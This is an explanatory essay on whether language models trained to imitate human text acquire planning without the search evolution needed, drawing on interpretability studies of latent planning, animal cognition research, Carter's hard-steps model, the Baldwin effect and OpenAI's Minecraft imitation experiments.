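# Whether imitating human text lets AI models skip the search that produced planning in evolution

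## The argument and what counts as planning

Planning is choosing actions by considering what they would lead to before taking them. For example, someone plans when they compare the arrival times of two trains before booking one. Natural selection produced animals that can plan, and it did so without any existing plans to copy. Mutations altered nervous systems, and the alterations spread when their carriers left more offspring.

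Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn from an enormous body of writing by people who could already plan, including recipes, chess commentary, proofs, project proposals and travel advice. Several writers have concluded that imitating this text lets the models skip the search that evolution needed to produce planning. Whether these writers are right depends on what made planning hard for evolution, how much of a person's planning is preserved in their writing, what forms inside a network as it learns to copy that writing, and what counts as planning.

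### How a model learns from text and from reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far through a fixed number of layers of computation and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a passage, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

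The network's weights start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first training stage, the network predicts each next token of existing text. Suppose the text reads "The train leaves at nine". The training program checks how much probability the network gave to "nine" after the first four words, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have raised that probability, and shifts all the weights slightly in the helpful direction. Pretraining repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of tokens.

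Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce the recorded actions of another agent. The simplest version goes by the name of behavioural cloning. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems, gives the quantity that behavioural cloning tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,\,a)} \log p_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here the sum runs over the N recorded examples, s is a situation, a is what the expert did in it, and p_θ(a|s) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to that action. The quantity shrinks as the network puts more probability on what the expert did. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, the formula describes pretraining. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) therefore treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. *Imitating Language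 via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the description to supervised fine-tuning, a later round of training on chosen example answers. The formula doesn't include how the expert's action turned out, so a recorded blunder counts as much as an excellent move.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in language models, and he thinks nothing like it happens in brains. A person who watches someone else swim can learn to predict the sights and sounds of swimming, but those predictions are not commands to the person's own arms. Turning them into commands takes something more, which in people includes wanting to imitate. For a language model, predicting a token and producing a token take the same form. If the model has learned that "a" comes next in some context, it outputs "a" in that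 context.

In reward training, or reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. Like natural selection, reward training is a form of outcome selection, meaning any process that keeps what succeeded and drops what failed. Developers today usually apply reward training after pretraining, which complicates the evidence because an ability in a finished chatbot may come partly from each.

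### The argument in five steps

The argument appears in the literature mostly in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Planning was hard for evolution to reach.
2. The difficulty lay in having to search for it without examples.
3. Human text contains the outputs of planners.
4. Training on text yields models that reproduce such outputs.
5. So models obtain planning without the search that evolution needed.

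Premise 1 is historical and depends on which animals plan and when the ability arose. Premise 2 explains why planning was hard to reach, and that explanation could be wrong even if planning was very hard to reach. Brains that plan may have used too much energy to be worth having in most habitats, or simple habits may have served most animals well enough. Examples to imitate would not have solved either problem. A model's quick progress may also be partly due to gradient descent, which calculates which way to move each weight, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations turning up.

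Premise 3 is plainly true, but "outputs" covers two different things. A finished plan is the set of steps a planner settled on, without the options it considered and rejected. A search trace is a written record of the search, including dead ends and backtracking. The scheduling system in *LM-GRASP* learns from finished plans, not search traces. Its expert is a local search program that keeps improving an ordering of jobs until it finds no better one nearby. The model is trained on the final orderings and learns to reproduce them one job at a time. The paper describes the model as replicating a construction logic "implicit" in these orderings. The larger argument needs to establish, among other things, how much logic a finished plan contains.

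*Where do you get your capabilities from?*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2023), gives the most general statement of the idea. The same kinds of subtask keep coming up, so a capable system must contain solutions to them, and some process has to put them there. Programmers can write solutions by hand, but far too many are needed. A system can instead consider the consequences of different options and search for one that works, which tailcalled calls consequentialism. Or it can copy agents that are already capable, which tailcalled calls "a shortcut to gaining capabilities". Text contains plain facts, such as the capital of Germany, and regularities that reflect a skill, such as sums followed by their correct answers. A model that learns to write similar text acquires some of these facts and skills.

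In the same essay, tailcalled argues that "the root of all capabilities is consequentialism", because each known way of gaining abilities either selects on consequences or takes its abilities from something that did. On this view, the search still had to happen, and imitation only spares the model from repeating it. Tailcalled also predicts that imitation should reach human level and a bit beyond, but not produce truly novel abilities. The achievements of current models do not test that prediction cleanly, because those models have also been trained with rewards.

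Tailcalled's essay should be used with caution here for two reasons. First, it uses "consequentialism" to cover human deliberation, markets, gradient descent and evolution (which it rates "very inefficient"), but evolution only keeps what has already worked, while a planner predicts what would work before acting. Second, the essay is about capabilities in general, and planning is an awkward example because it is a way of finding solutions. A person can copy many solutions to subtasks from a page without learning how anyone found them.

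Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He describes it as the version of evolution that is practically possible with present technology. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, he says, but imitating internet documents produces a system with a lot of built-in knowledge and intelligence, and reward training can start from there. His experience at OpenAI supports this to some extent. He worked on a project to build agents that operated web pages with keyboard and mouse, but the agents acted at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and the agents work much better. This is one engineer's recollection of one project, but it fits premise 2 well.

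Patel objects that evolution does not hand down knowledge. The human genome is about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it must encode something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge. Pretraining seems to pass on the knowledge itself. Karpathy grants that the point is subtle and replies that pretraining does two separate things. The network picks up facts, and it also develops "little circuits and algorithms" as it absorbs the patterns in the text. He suspects that the facts get in the way and would like to remove some of them. His example of such an algorithm is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from the text in front of it. He does not offer planning as an example, so the exchange leaves open whether pretraining builds a planning algorithm.

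Byrnes draws the contrast most sharply. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that there are in practice only two ways an AI could find actions that accomplish something impressive. It can search for actions that achieve its goals, or it can do what a skilled human would do. He thinks today's language models work almost entirely in the second way. *Foom & Doom 2* gives a figure of 99 percent, based on a partly invented example. Humans, by contrast, invented language, science and industry without training data from outside.

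### Good plans and a planning mechanism

The word "planning" in the conclusion can mean two things. On the output reading, models asked for a route, a proof strategy or a schedule produce one that would achieve the goal. On the mechanism reading, models contain a computation that works out what different actions would lead to and selects one on that basis. The five steps support the output reading fairly directly, at least for problems like those in the text. They support the mechanism reading only with the added premise that a network must plan to predict a planner's words well. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, rejects a closely related premise in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*.

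Training a model to predict the next token does not rule out planning, because the training objective does not dictate what computation the network uses to make its predictions. Scott Alexander (2026) explains this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing training to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum uses ordinary arithmetic and is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander's example from AI is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line along a spiral-shaped curve in a six-dimensional space, which nobody would have guessed from the objective.

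The training objective neither rules out a planning mechanism nor guarantees one, so finding out whether a model has one requires examining the model. Byrnes attributes a language model's skilful output to what humans would write in similar circumstances, and contrasts this with output that comes from an AI's own explicit plan. But in the discussion below his 2026 essay, he also says that models capture deep knowledge, and he distances himself from people who dismiss them as parrots. An ability learned by imitation can still rely on a good deal of internal machinery.

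### A scale for judging the evidence

Suppose someone asks a language model how to get from Leeds to Brighton by train before noon. The model's answer is a good plan with a morning train to London King's Cross, a short walk to St Pancras and a direct train to Brighton. At least four processes could have produced this plan, and they differ in how much of the definition of planning they satisfy.

The model may be giving a recalled plan, such as an answer someone posted to this question on a travel forum years ago. Only the person who wrote that answer compared the routes. If the user adds that the line from St Pancras is closed today, a model relying only on recall will still give the same route.

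A heuristic is a learned rule that goes from a situation to an action without comparing outcomes. An example is "From the north of England to the south coast, change in London." This rule gives sensible answers for pairs of towns that no text ever mentioned together, so a correct answer to a new question does not by itself show that the model planned. It gives a poor answer for Manchester to Bournemouth, where direct trains avoid London. A network can hold a vast number of such rules, with layers of exceptions, and a large enough stock of them would be difficult to tell from planning by looking only at the model's answers.

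Latent planning requires an unwritten internal representation of a later word or idea that both causes the model to produce it and shapes the words leading up to it. In the Leeds example, a representation of St Pancras is already active when the model has just written "At King's Cross,". That representation later causes the model to write "St Pancras", and it also leads the model to write "walk across the road to" beforehand, where it might otherwise have written "take the Underground to". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts this with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps.

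The definition of planning follows *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which sets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation causes the model to output a particular token or concept more than one position ahead. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to produce a context that fits that token or concept. In the paper's example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so both conditions hold if a representation of "accountant" makes it choose "an" over "a". The second condition fails for "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may well be active at "Texas" and lead the model to write "Austin" two words later, but the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

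Much earlier work looked for planning with probes, small classifiers that test whether some information can be read from a network's internal activity. If a probe could read off a later word, researchers took that as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that a probe could also predict the later tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no planning, and that probes sometimes pick up information the network never uses. Interventions are better evidence because they test whether internal activity affects the output. In activation patching, for example, researchers replace part of that activity with activity from another input and see whether the output changes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes an intervention in its definition of planning. An internal feature must encode the later token, and subtracting that feature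 at an earlier position must affect the token when the model writes the passage again.

Neither definition specifies where the target must come from. The model may have taken St Pancras from a forum post, in which case it is recalling a plan and using latent planning to word it. The definitions also don't require the model to have considered Victoria, the other London station with fast trains to Brighton. Latent planning does prepare for what comes later, but it can occur without any choice among alternatives.

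Internal search is computation inside a network that generates several possible courses of action and compares their predicted results. Before writing about London, the model would represent the routes through St Pancras and Victoria, estimate when each reaches Brighton, and choose the better one. This is close to what engineers mean by planning. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how speakers choose their words, describes the engineers' usage as forward simulation, in which an agent simulates possible futures and chooses its current action by their expected value. Evidence of internal search therefore requires more than finding St Pancras in the network's activity, however early it appears. Researchers would need to find both routes and a predicted result for each, then show that worsening the predicted arrival through St Pancras switches the answer to Victoria.

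A model can also write out both routes, compare their times in the text, and then recommend one. This spreads the comparison over many forward passes, with the text serving as memory, so no single pass has to contain a search. If the comparison actually determines the recommendation, this is planning by the definition at the start of this section, but it is not internal search.

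## Why planning was hard for evolution to reach

Brains are more than 500 million years old, but good evidence of planning comes from only a few groups of animals, mainly mammals and birds. At least four things could explain why planners took so long to appear. The algorithm, meaning the procedure by which a brain imagines actions and compares their results, may have been unlikely to arise through mutation. Most animals' senses may have been too short-ranged to give them time to plan. The brain tissue needed for planning may have used more energy than planning helped animals gain. Or habits may have worked just as well as planning in the places where most animals lived.

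According to premise 2 of the argument, planning was hard to reach because evolution had to search for the algorithm without examples. Much of the biological evidence, however, points to the other three difficulties.

### Planning and habit in animals

Early vertebrates could manage with heuristics. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* describes a forebrain that learned to recognise combinations such as hunger plus food ahead, and then strengthened the circuits for approaching. The animal did not need to represent what approaching would lead to.

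In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats at a fork in a maze often paused and glanced in each direction before choosing. He proposed that they were trying out the options in imagination. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) describes later evidence for his idea from place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Place cells normally fire when the animal is at a particular spot. While a rat hesitates at a fork, however, they fire in patterns that represent the different routes ahead, which is about as close as animal research comes to observing internal search directly.

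Behaviour alone is harder to interpret, because a mouse that reaches its goal quickly may have memorised the turns or may just be heading in the goal's general direction. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to distinguish planning from both. Mice had to reach a visually marked goal in a complex maze, with a new random start and goal on every trial. A single memorised route is therefore useless, and walls can make the straight-line direction misleading.

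### A simulated chase in water and on land

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) uses computer simulations to find out where planning is useful. A prey animal on a grid of 15 by 15 squares has to reach a safe square before a predator catches it. The predator is on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. At each step, it has a 75 percent chance of pursuing the prey and otherwise moves at random.

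The researchers compared two kinds of prey. Planning prey imagine their own possible moves and the predator's responses, take the step they estimate is best, and then plan again. The researchers varied the limit on imagined situations before each move from 1 to 5,000. Habit prey choose from a stock of complete routes that have worked before, favouring those with the best record, and follow the chosen route to the end whatever the predator does. The stock came from successful escapes by planning prey, so the habit prey were in effect copying finished plans.

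The first landscape was an empty grid, representing open water, in which the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from extra planning. But habit did about as well as planning at every visual range, because in nearly all the successful escapes the prey kept to the edge of the grid, and repeating an earlier edge route worked as well as planning a new one.

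To model land, the researchers generated 200 landscapes with obstacles, from almost bare to densely packed, and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. Planning clearly beat habit only at moderate levels of clutter, where open patches alternate with cover. There the planning prey hid behind obstacles and drew the predator off course, and the right move depended on what the predator had just done. In bare or crowded landscapes, the successful routes were again much alike, and habit did about as well as planning. The advantage of planning also depended on long sight. In the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, planning prey that could see only five squares or fewer did no better than habit prey that could see far.

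These results suggest why planning might have helped on land and not in water. Vertebrates began to move ashore around 380 million years ago, and their visual range grew about a hundredfold. *From water to land* describes this as a change from seeing for metres to seeing for kilometres. A fish often has about a second to react to a predator, and a specialised nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, triggers its escape. Mugan and MacIver also compared the gaps between obstacles in their landscapes with those in natural habitats. By this measure, open seabed was too bare for planning to help much and coral reef was too cluttered, while the landscapes that favoured planning resembled savanna.

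The simulations are good evidence that senses and habitat matter, at least for chases. They don't show how hard the planning algorithm was to find, because the researchers wrote it into the prey, along with a complete map and an accurate model of the predator. The researchers also compared planning with a weak alternative. A real animal could follow a heuristic such as "keep a rock between yourself and the predator", which responds to each of the predator's moves without imagining any outcomes. Planning might lose some of its advantage in the savanna-like landscapes when compared with a good set of such rules.

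Mugan and MacIver think planning probably first evolved in situations slower than chases, such as when an animal with a good sense of smell works out safe paths through new territory. Once the territory is familiar, the animal can rely on habit. On this account, visual pursuit on land favoured a more demanding kind of planning, in which the situation keeps changing.

### The price of a planning brain

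Many reptiles live on land and see well, but researchers have found less evidence that they plan than that they form mental maps. Long-range vision and a suitable habitat were therefore probably not enough for planning to evolve.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that the amount of computation required hindered the evolution of planning in reptiles. Each additional step an animal plans ahead multiplies the number of possible sequences of moves. The simulated prey can move in four directions, so it has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, about as many as 5,000 imagined situations can cover. The shortest route to safety took fourteen moves, and there are about 268 million sequences of that length. Following a habit takes the same amount of computation at every step, however long the route.

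An animal can reduce this burden by planning only where it matters. Mugan and MacIver tested a hybrid prey that relied on habit in poorly connected parts of the landscape and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones. In the complex landscapes, it survived about as often as prey that always planned. But even an animal that plans only occasionally has to maintain the neurons for planning all the time, and neurons use a lot of energy.

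Osvath and Johansson's account centres on this energy demand. Warm-blooded animals have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size and use about 20 times as much energy. Species with relatively large brains live shorter lives among reptiles but longer lives among warm-blooded animals. Osvath and Johansson infer that a reptile's extra brain tissue competes with the rest of its body for energy, while a bird's or a mammal's helps it find the food that fuels that tissue. A warm-blooded animal can travel far and stay active on a cold night, so it benefits from comparing distant feeding places before setting out.

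This evidence is correlational, and warm-bloodedness changed a great deal besides foraging. But a lizard would have needed more food to run a rat's planning circuits, which would explain why reptiles didn't evolve them. Eyesight alone doesn't explain this.

### Separate origins in birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 325 million years ago. It was cold-blooded, and its brain was probably much like a lizard's. Osvath and Johansson argue that the two lineages then independently evolved the ability to simulate events. Mammals developed a prefrontal cortex, and birds, whose brains are organised differently, developed a region with a similar role.

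The evidence for birds is less complete. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports no published tests outside mammals for the pausing that Tolman saw in rats, although some birds plan their foraging paths. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) also mentions one crow, Betty, that bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

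Among invertebrates, Mugan and MacIver say the evidence of planning is best for jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both see exceptionally well for invertebrates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so any planning in octopuses almost certainly evolved separately.

Planning in birds and mammals built on an ability that fish already had. Fish had a mental map of their surroundings, which depended on their version of the hippocampus and let them take shortcuts and reach a goal from a new starting point. An animal can have such a map without being able to plan, but Osvath and Johansson think planning came from joining this old map to a newer ability to simulate events.

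If planning evolved at least twice after animals had good eyesight, were warm-blooded and lived on land, then finding the algorithm cannot have been extremely unlikely from that point on, which counts against premise 2. Some artificial agents have also learned to plan without examples, from reward alone.

### Hard steps

The long delay before planners appeared might still suggest that something very unlikely had to happen. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter developed a way of reasoning about such delays, which he updated in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). A hard step is one that would eventually happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. In Carter's example, rolling two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with only a dozen.

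Suppose that intelligent life requires n hard steps in a fixed order, that step i happens at a low rate λᵢ, and that the planet stays habitable for a time T. The chance of completing all the steps is then approximately

$$P(T) \approx \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n}{n!}\,T^n$$

With six hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of success by 2⁶ = 64. On the few planets that succeed, the k-th step falls on average at

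$$\bar{t}_k = \frac{kT}{n+1}$$

This second formula does not include the rates. When every step is very unlikely, the dates of the successful steps are distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T, which divide it into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average.

Carter takes T to be about 6 billion years and finds that six steps fit well. The average gap is then 6/7 of a billion years, or about 0.86 billion. The table compares the model's dates with Carter's candidates, assuming the Earth is 4.5 billion years old.

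| Step | Carter's candidate | Average date in the model (billion years after the Earth formed) | Approximate actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin of life | 0.9 | Too early to date |
| 2 | Photosynthesising bacteria | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Cells with nuclei | 2.6 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| 4 | Sexual reproduction | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Large multicellular animals | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | Humans | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The match is rough, but the model predicts scatter about as large as the gaps. Carter accepts that any number of steps from four to eight would fit the time Earth has left as a habitable planet.

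On a planet where intelligence did evolve, the time a hard step took is almost unrelated to how hard it was, so a long wait for planning is a poor measure of how improbable planning was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks that would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. On the rare occasions when all five open in time, the three hardest locks take roughly equal shares of the hour. The same would be true if one of those three normally took a million years.

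Published lists of hard steps hardly mention planning animals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compiles eight such lists from 1983 to 2021. All eight include the arrival of humans, under names such as "human intelligence" or "civilization". Only one, by McKay in 1996, includes animal intelligence as a separate step. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who wrote another of the lists, required a hard step to have happened only once in the history of life. If birds and mammals evolved planning independently, animal planning fails that test, as do eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times.

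Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. An innovation may look unique because other lineages that had it died out, or because the first species to have it took over the niche and kept later ones from evolving it. Human-level intelligence may have appeared several times among our relatives before our species displaced the rest. They argue that oxygen can explain why humans arrived so late, without a run of improbable events, because the atmosphere has reliably held enough for people to live in only during about the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Carter had already considered the rise of oxygen, and he treated it as a consequence of one of the hard steps.

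Mills and colleagues offer their account as a testable alternative to Carter's, not a refutation of it. They also say that a newly suitable environment explains when an innovation appeared but not how it arose. Similarly, the move onto land may explain why planning did not evolve earlier, but that would not show that the algorithm was easy to find once vertebrates lived on land.

### What observers can infer from their own existence

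The fact that evolution produced human intelligence doesn't show how difficult it was to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by imagining two universes. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and in the other it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilisation that looks back at its own history finds that evolution produced it. We therefore can't tell which kind of universe we live in from the mere existence of human planners, or of any earlier innovation that human intelligence depended on.

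Planning in crows is better evidence, because humans would presumably exist whether or not crows could plan. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation for echolocation applies equally well here. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that bird planning evolves on 1 percent of planets like ours or on all of them. Seeing it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

This calculation assumes that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers, which philosophers dispute. Under the main rival rule, one's own existence also favours hypotheses with many observers, which makes extremely rare intelligence look very improbable from the start. So under either rule, planning does not look extremely hard to reach for animals that already have a nervous system.

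Two reservations remain. First, birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited nerve cells, which evolved only once, and perhaps other useful features that nobody has identified. If those features took extraordinary luck to evolve, every later lineage benefited from it. Second, no other lineage has independently reached human-level intelligence, so we can't learn from crows how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's. This matters for language models because the plans in their training text include proofs and five-year projects, which are far more complex than a rat's choice at a fork. Premise 1 may hold for human planning even if simpler planning evolved fairly easily in animals.

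### How learning makes the search easier

Natural selection works best when each small change helps a little. If half a planning mechanism is useless, selection has nothing to favour until the whole mechanism is in place. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a small model to show how learning during an animal's life can ease this problem.

Each organism in the model has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations is useful, and a network with 19 correct settings is no better than one with none. Without learning, evolution can only search at random, and in Hinton and Nowlan's simulations it never solved the problem. Even if an organism had the right combination, its offspring would probably lose it, because mating would mix its genes with those of a partner that had the wrong ones.

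Hinton and Nowlan then let each gene either fix its connection as present or absent, or leave a switch for the organism to set. The organism tries random switch settings throughout its life and keeps the right combination if it finds it.

Suppose an organism gets 1,000 tries. With ten correct genes and ten open switches, it faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings and has about a 62 percent chance of finding the right one. With eight correct genes and twelve switches the chance is about 22 percent, and with twelve correct genes and eight switches it is about 98 percent. Each additional correct gene now brings an advantage, so selection can accumulate them gradually. A single wrong gene still makes the right setting impossible to reach, because learning can't change it.

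In the simulation, evolution with learning needed far fewer than a million organisms to find the good network. Nothing an organism learned entered its genes, but organisms whose genes left less to learn tended to succeed more often and leave more offspring. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), a commentary on the model, describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The selection pressure to set the remaining switches genetically weakens towards the end, because an organism with only two or three open switches finds the right settings almost at once.

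Hinton and Nowlan deliberately made the problem unrealistically hard, and they say the effect matters little if evolution already has a gradual path to follow. The organism must also be able to recognise success, or it would discard the right settings along with the wrong ones. Animals can do this in many situations, since they can tell eating from going hungry and escape from injury. If animals could learn some components of planning this way, evolution did not have to assemble the whole mechanism by mutation before any of it was useful, and searching without examples was a smaller obstacle than premise 2 suggests.

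The problem would have been trivial if animals could see the right network, because copying 20 settings takes 20 observations. But animals can see only one another's behaviour, not the wiring behind it, and behaviour leaves out the rejected alternatives, as a finished plan does.

### What a genome passes on

Genes can specify nearly every connection in a network with 20 connections, but not in a human brain. Patel puts the human genome at three gigabytes, or about 24 billion bits. Spread over nearly 100 billion neurons, that is about a quarter of a bit per neuron, and each neuron has many connections.

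Karpathy agreed with Patel that the genome must encode learning algorithms, but he pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. That leaves little time to learn, so genes evidently pass on some complicated skills almost ready for use. But the genome is too small to hold a separate response for each of the countless situations a person may face, which favours compact, general methods such as learning and planning over specific rules.

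Pretraining works under a looser limit because it writes directly into billions of weights, which leaves room for an enormous number of heuristics. Evolution's arrival at a planning mechanism is therefore weak evidence that training on text will produce one. Pretraining is still under some pressure to compress. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has about 0.07 bits of weights for every token of its training text. A model of that size can't store its training text word for word, so it has to find regularities, but those may just as easily be heuristics as a procedure for planning.

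### Which difficulties examples could remove

Examples could directly remove only one of the four difficulties, finding the algorithm. Search traces are more likely to do this than finished plans.

Having examples to imitate does not reduce the computation needed to compare possible futures. A network that compares several futures still has to compute them, and the number of possibilities grows as quickly for a network as for the simulated prey. Developers meet this demand with chips and electricity, which are easier to increase than a lizard's food supply.

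Text helps with the limited reach of the senses by describing the world rather than by providing plans to copy. A model can read about consequences that are years away or on another continent, which an animal could not see. It can also miss things that the writers noticed but left out.

For a language model, the training task plays the role that habitat played in evolution. If heuristics predict the next token as well as planning does, training favours a planning mechanism no more than Mugan and MacIver's simulated open water favoured prey that planned.

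## What examples supply that trial and error does not

The value of an example depends on how long the learner would have taken to find the solution alone. Suppose a task consists of 20 decisions with 10 options each, and only one of the 10²⁰ possible sequences succeeds. A learner that guesses at random, and finds out only at the end whether the whole sequence worked, needs 10²⁰ attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 3,000 years. A learner that sees one successful attempt can repeat it.

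Information theory expresses the difference in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a random guess is right with probability p, singling out the right answer takes

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. Here that is 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 bits, and one demonstration supplies all of them. A failed attempt supplies almost nothing, because it rules out only one sequence in 10²⁰. But if the learner happens to succeed by itself, that success also supplies 66 bits. The demonstration is valuable because somebody else has already gone through the failures.

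The saving is much smaller if the learner gets a reward after each correct decision. It can try the options for the first decision until one earns a reward, keep that option and move on to the second decision. With ten options for each of 20 decisions, this takes at most 200 tries. The demonstration still carries 66 bits, but it replaces at most 200 tries instead of 10²⁰. Examples therefore save the most work when rewards are sparse, meaning that a learner must get many things right before it receives any reward. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms also faced this problem until learning gave partly correct genes an advantage.

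A demonstration that shows the correct sequence of steps for a task is a finished plan. It helps with a task that needs a different sequence only if the two tasks have something in common. After many demonstrations, the learner might pick up a heuristic that works for most tasks, or it might work out how the demonstrators find their sequences. Counting the bits of information that the demonstrations supply does not show which of these it has learned.

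### Byrnes's estimate for language models

Byrnes estimates that 99 percent of a language model's skill comes from imitation, based partly on a calculation of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines asking a model for a difficult proof and guesses the probability of a correct answer at each stage of training. The table adds the average number of attempts per correct proof and the bits gained at each stage.

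| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Attempts per correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 1,000 | 156 |
| After training on ratings by people or AI | 1% | 100 | 3.3 |
| After reward training on checkable answers | 30% | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the roughly 164 bits, or 95 percent. Later training therefore accounts for 5 percent on Byrnes's numbers, but he gives it 1 percent. His footnotes don't explain the difference. In one he refers back to this example, and in another he mentions a study with real figures for the last stage, which he is not sure he trusts. He calls the example "somewhat-made-up", so the discrepancy matters less than what the calculation leaves out.

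The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing any particular string of ten tokens, and a difficult proof is much longer than that. With a starting probability of 10⁻²⁴⁸, pretraining's share would be 99 percent. But most of the extra bits would come from learning words, grammar and mathematical notation, and a model that wrote fluent but invalid proofs would have gained most of them. A high share for pretraining is therefore weak evidence that pretraining taught the model to plan.

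The calculation explains why the order of training matters. A model with a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof would never produce one for reward training to reinforce, whereas a model with a one in 1,000 chance would produce them regularly. Byrnes therefore describes later training as favouring some of the behaviours that pretraining produced over others, rather than building new ones. He adds that later training changes the weights much less than pretraining does, and he accepts that his rule of thumb might fail if developers expand reward training enough.

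### Two things to learn from a demonstration

Learners also differ in what they get from a demonstration. Byrnes gives the example of watching Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and can use this in their own plans, including ones Ahmed never had. A language model instead learns the action itself, because it writes what it has learned to predict.

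Pretraining may also teach a model about consequences, since text often describes them. But a model can go directly from observation to action only because text records the same actions the model will later take. Most recordings of human behaviour leave out the actions an imitator would need to copy. A video of someone playing a computer game, for instance, shows the screen but not the keys the player pressed.

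### Minecraft with human examples

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to imitate such videos and used it to measure how much human examples help. They ran their experiments at OpenAI in Minecraft, a game where players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools.

The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network that infers a player's action from the images before and after it. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the players' probable actions. The researchers trained a model to imitate these actions, a method called behavioural cloning, and the resulting model could play.

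The researchers then set the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, make wooden and then stone tools, mine and smelt iron, and finally dig for diamonds. The agents earned a reward for each item along the way, so they could start learning before they completed the whole sequence.

Even so, the first reward was hard to reach by chance. Gathering a single log requires attacking the tree for 60 consecutive steps, which a person does by holding down a button for three seconds. Baker and colleagues put the chance of doing this at random at 1 in 2⁶⁰, or 60 bits, nearly as many as in the task with 20 decisions.

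The researchers applied reward training from three starting points.

| Starting point | Result after reward training |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and never gathered logs reliably |
| Imitation of online videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but failed to smelt iron |
| Imitation of online videos, then of videos about the early game | Diamonds in almost 20% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

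People with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15 percent of games and made the pickaxe in 12 percent.

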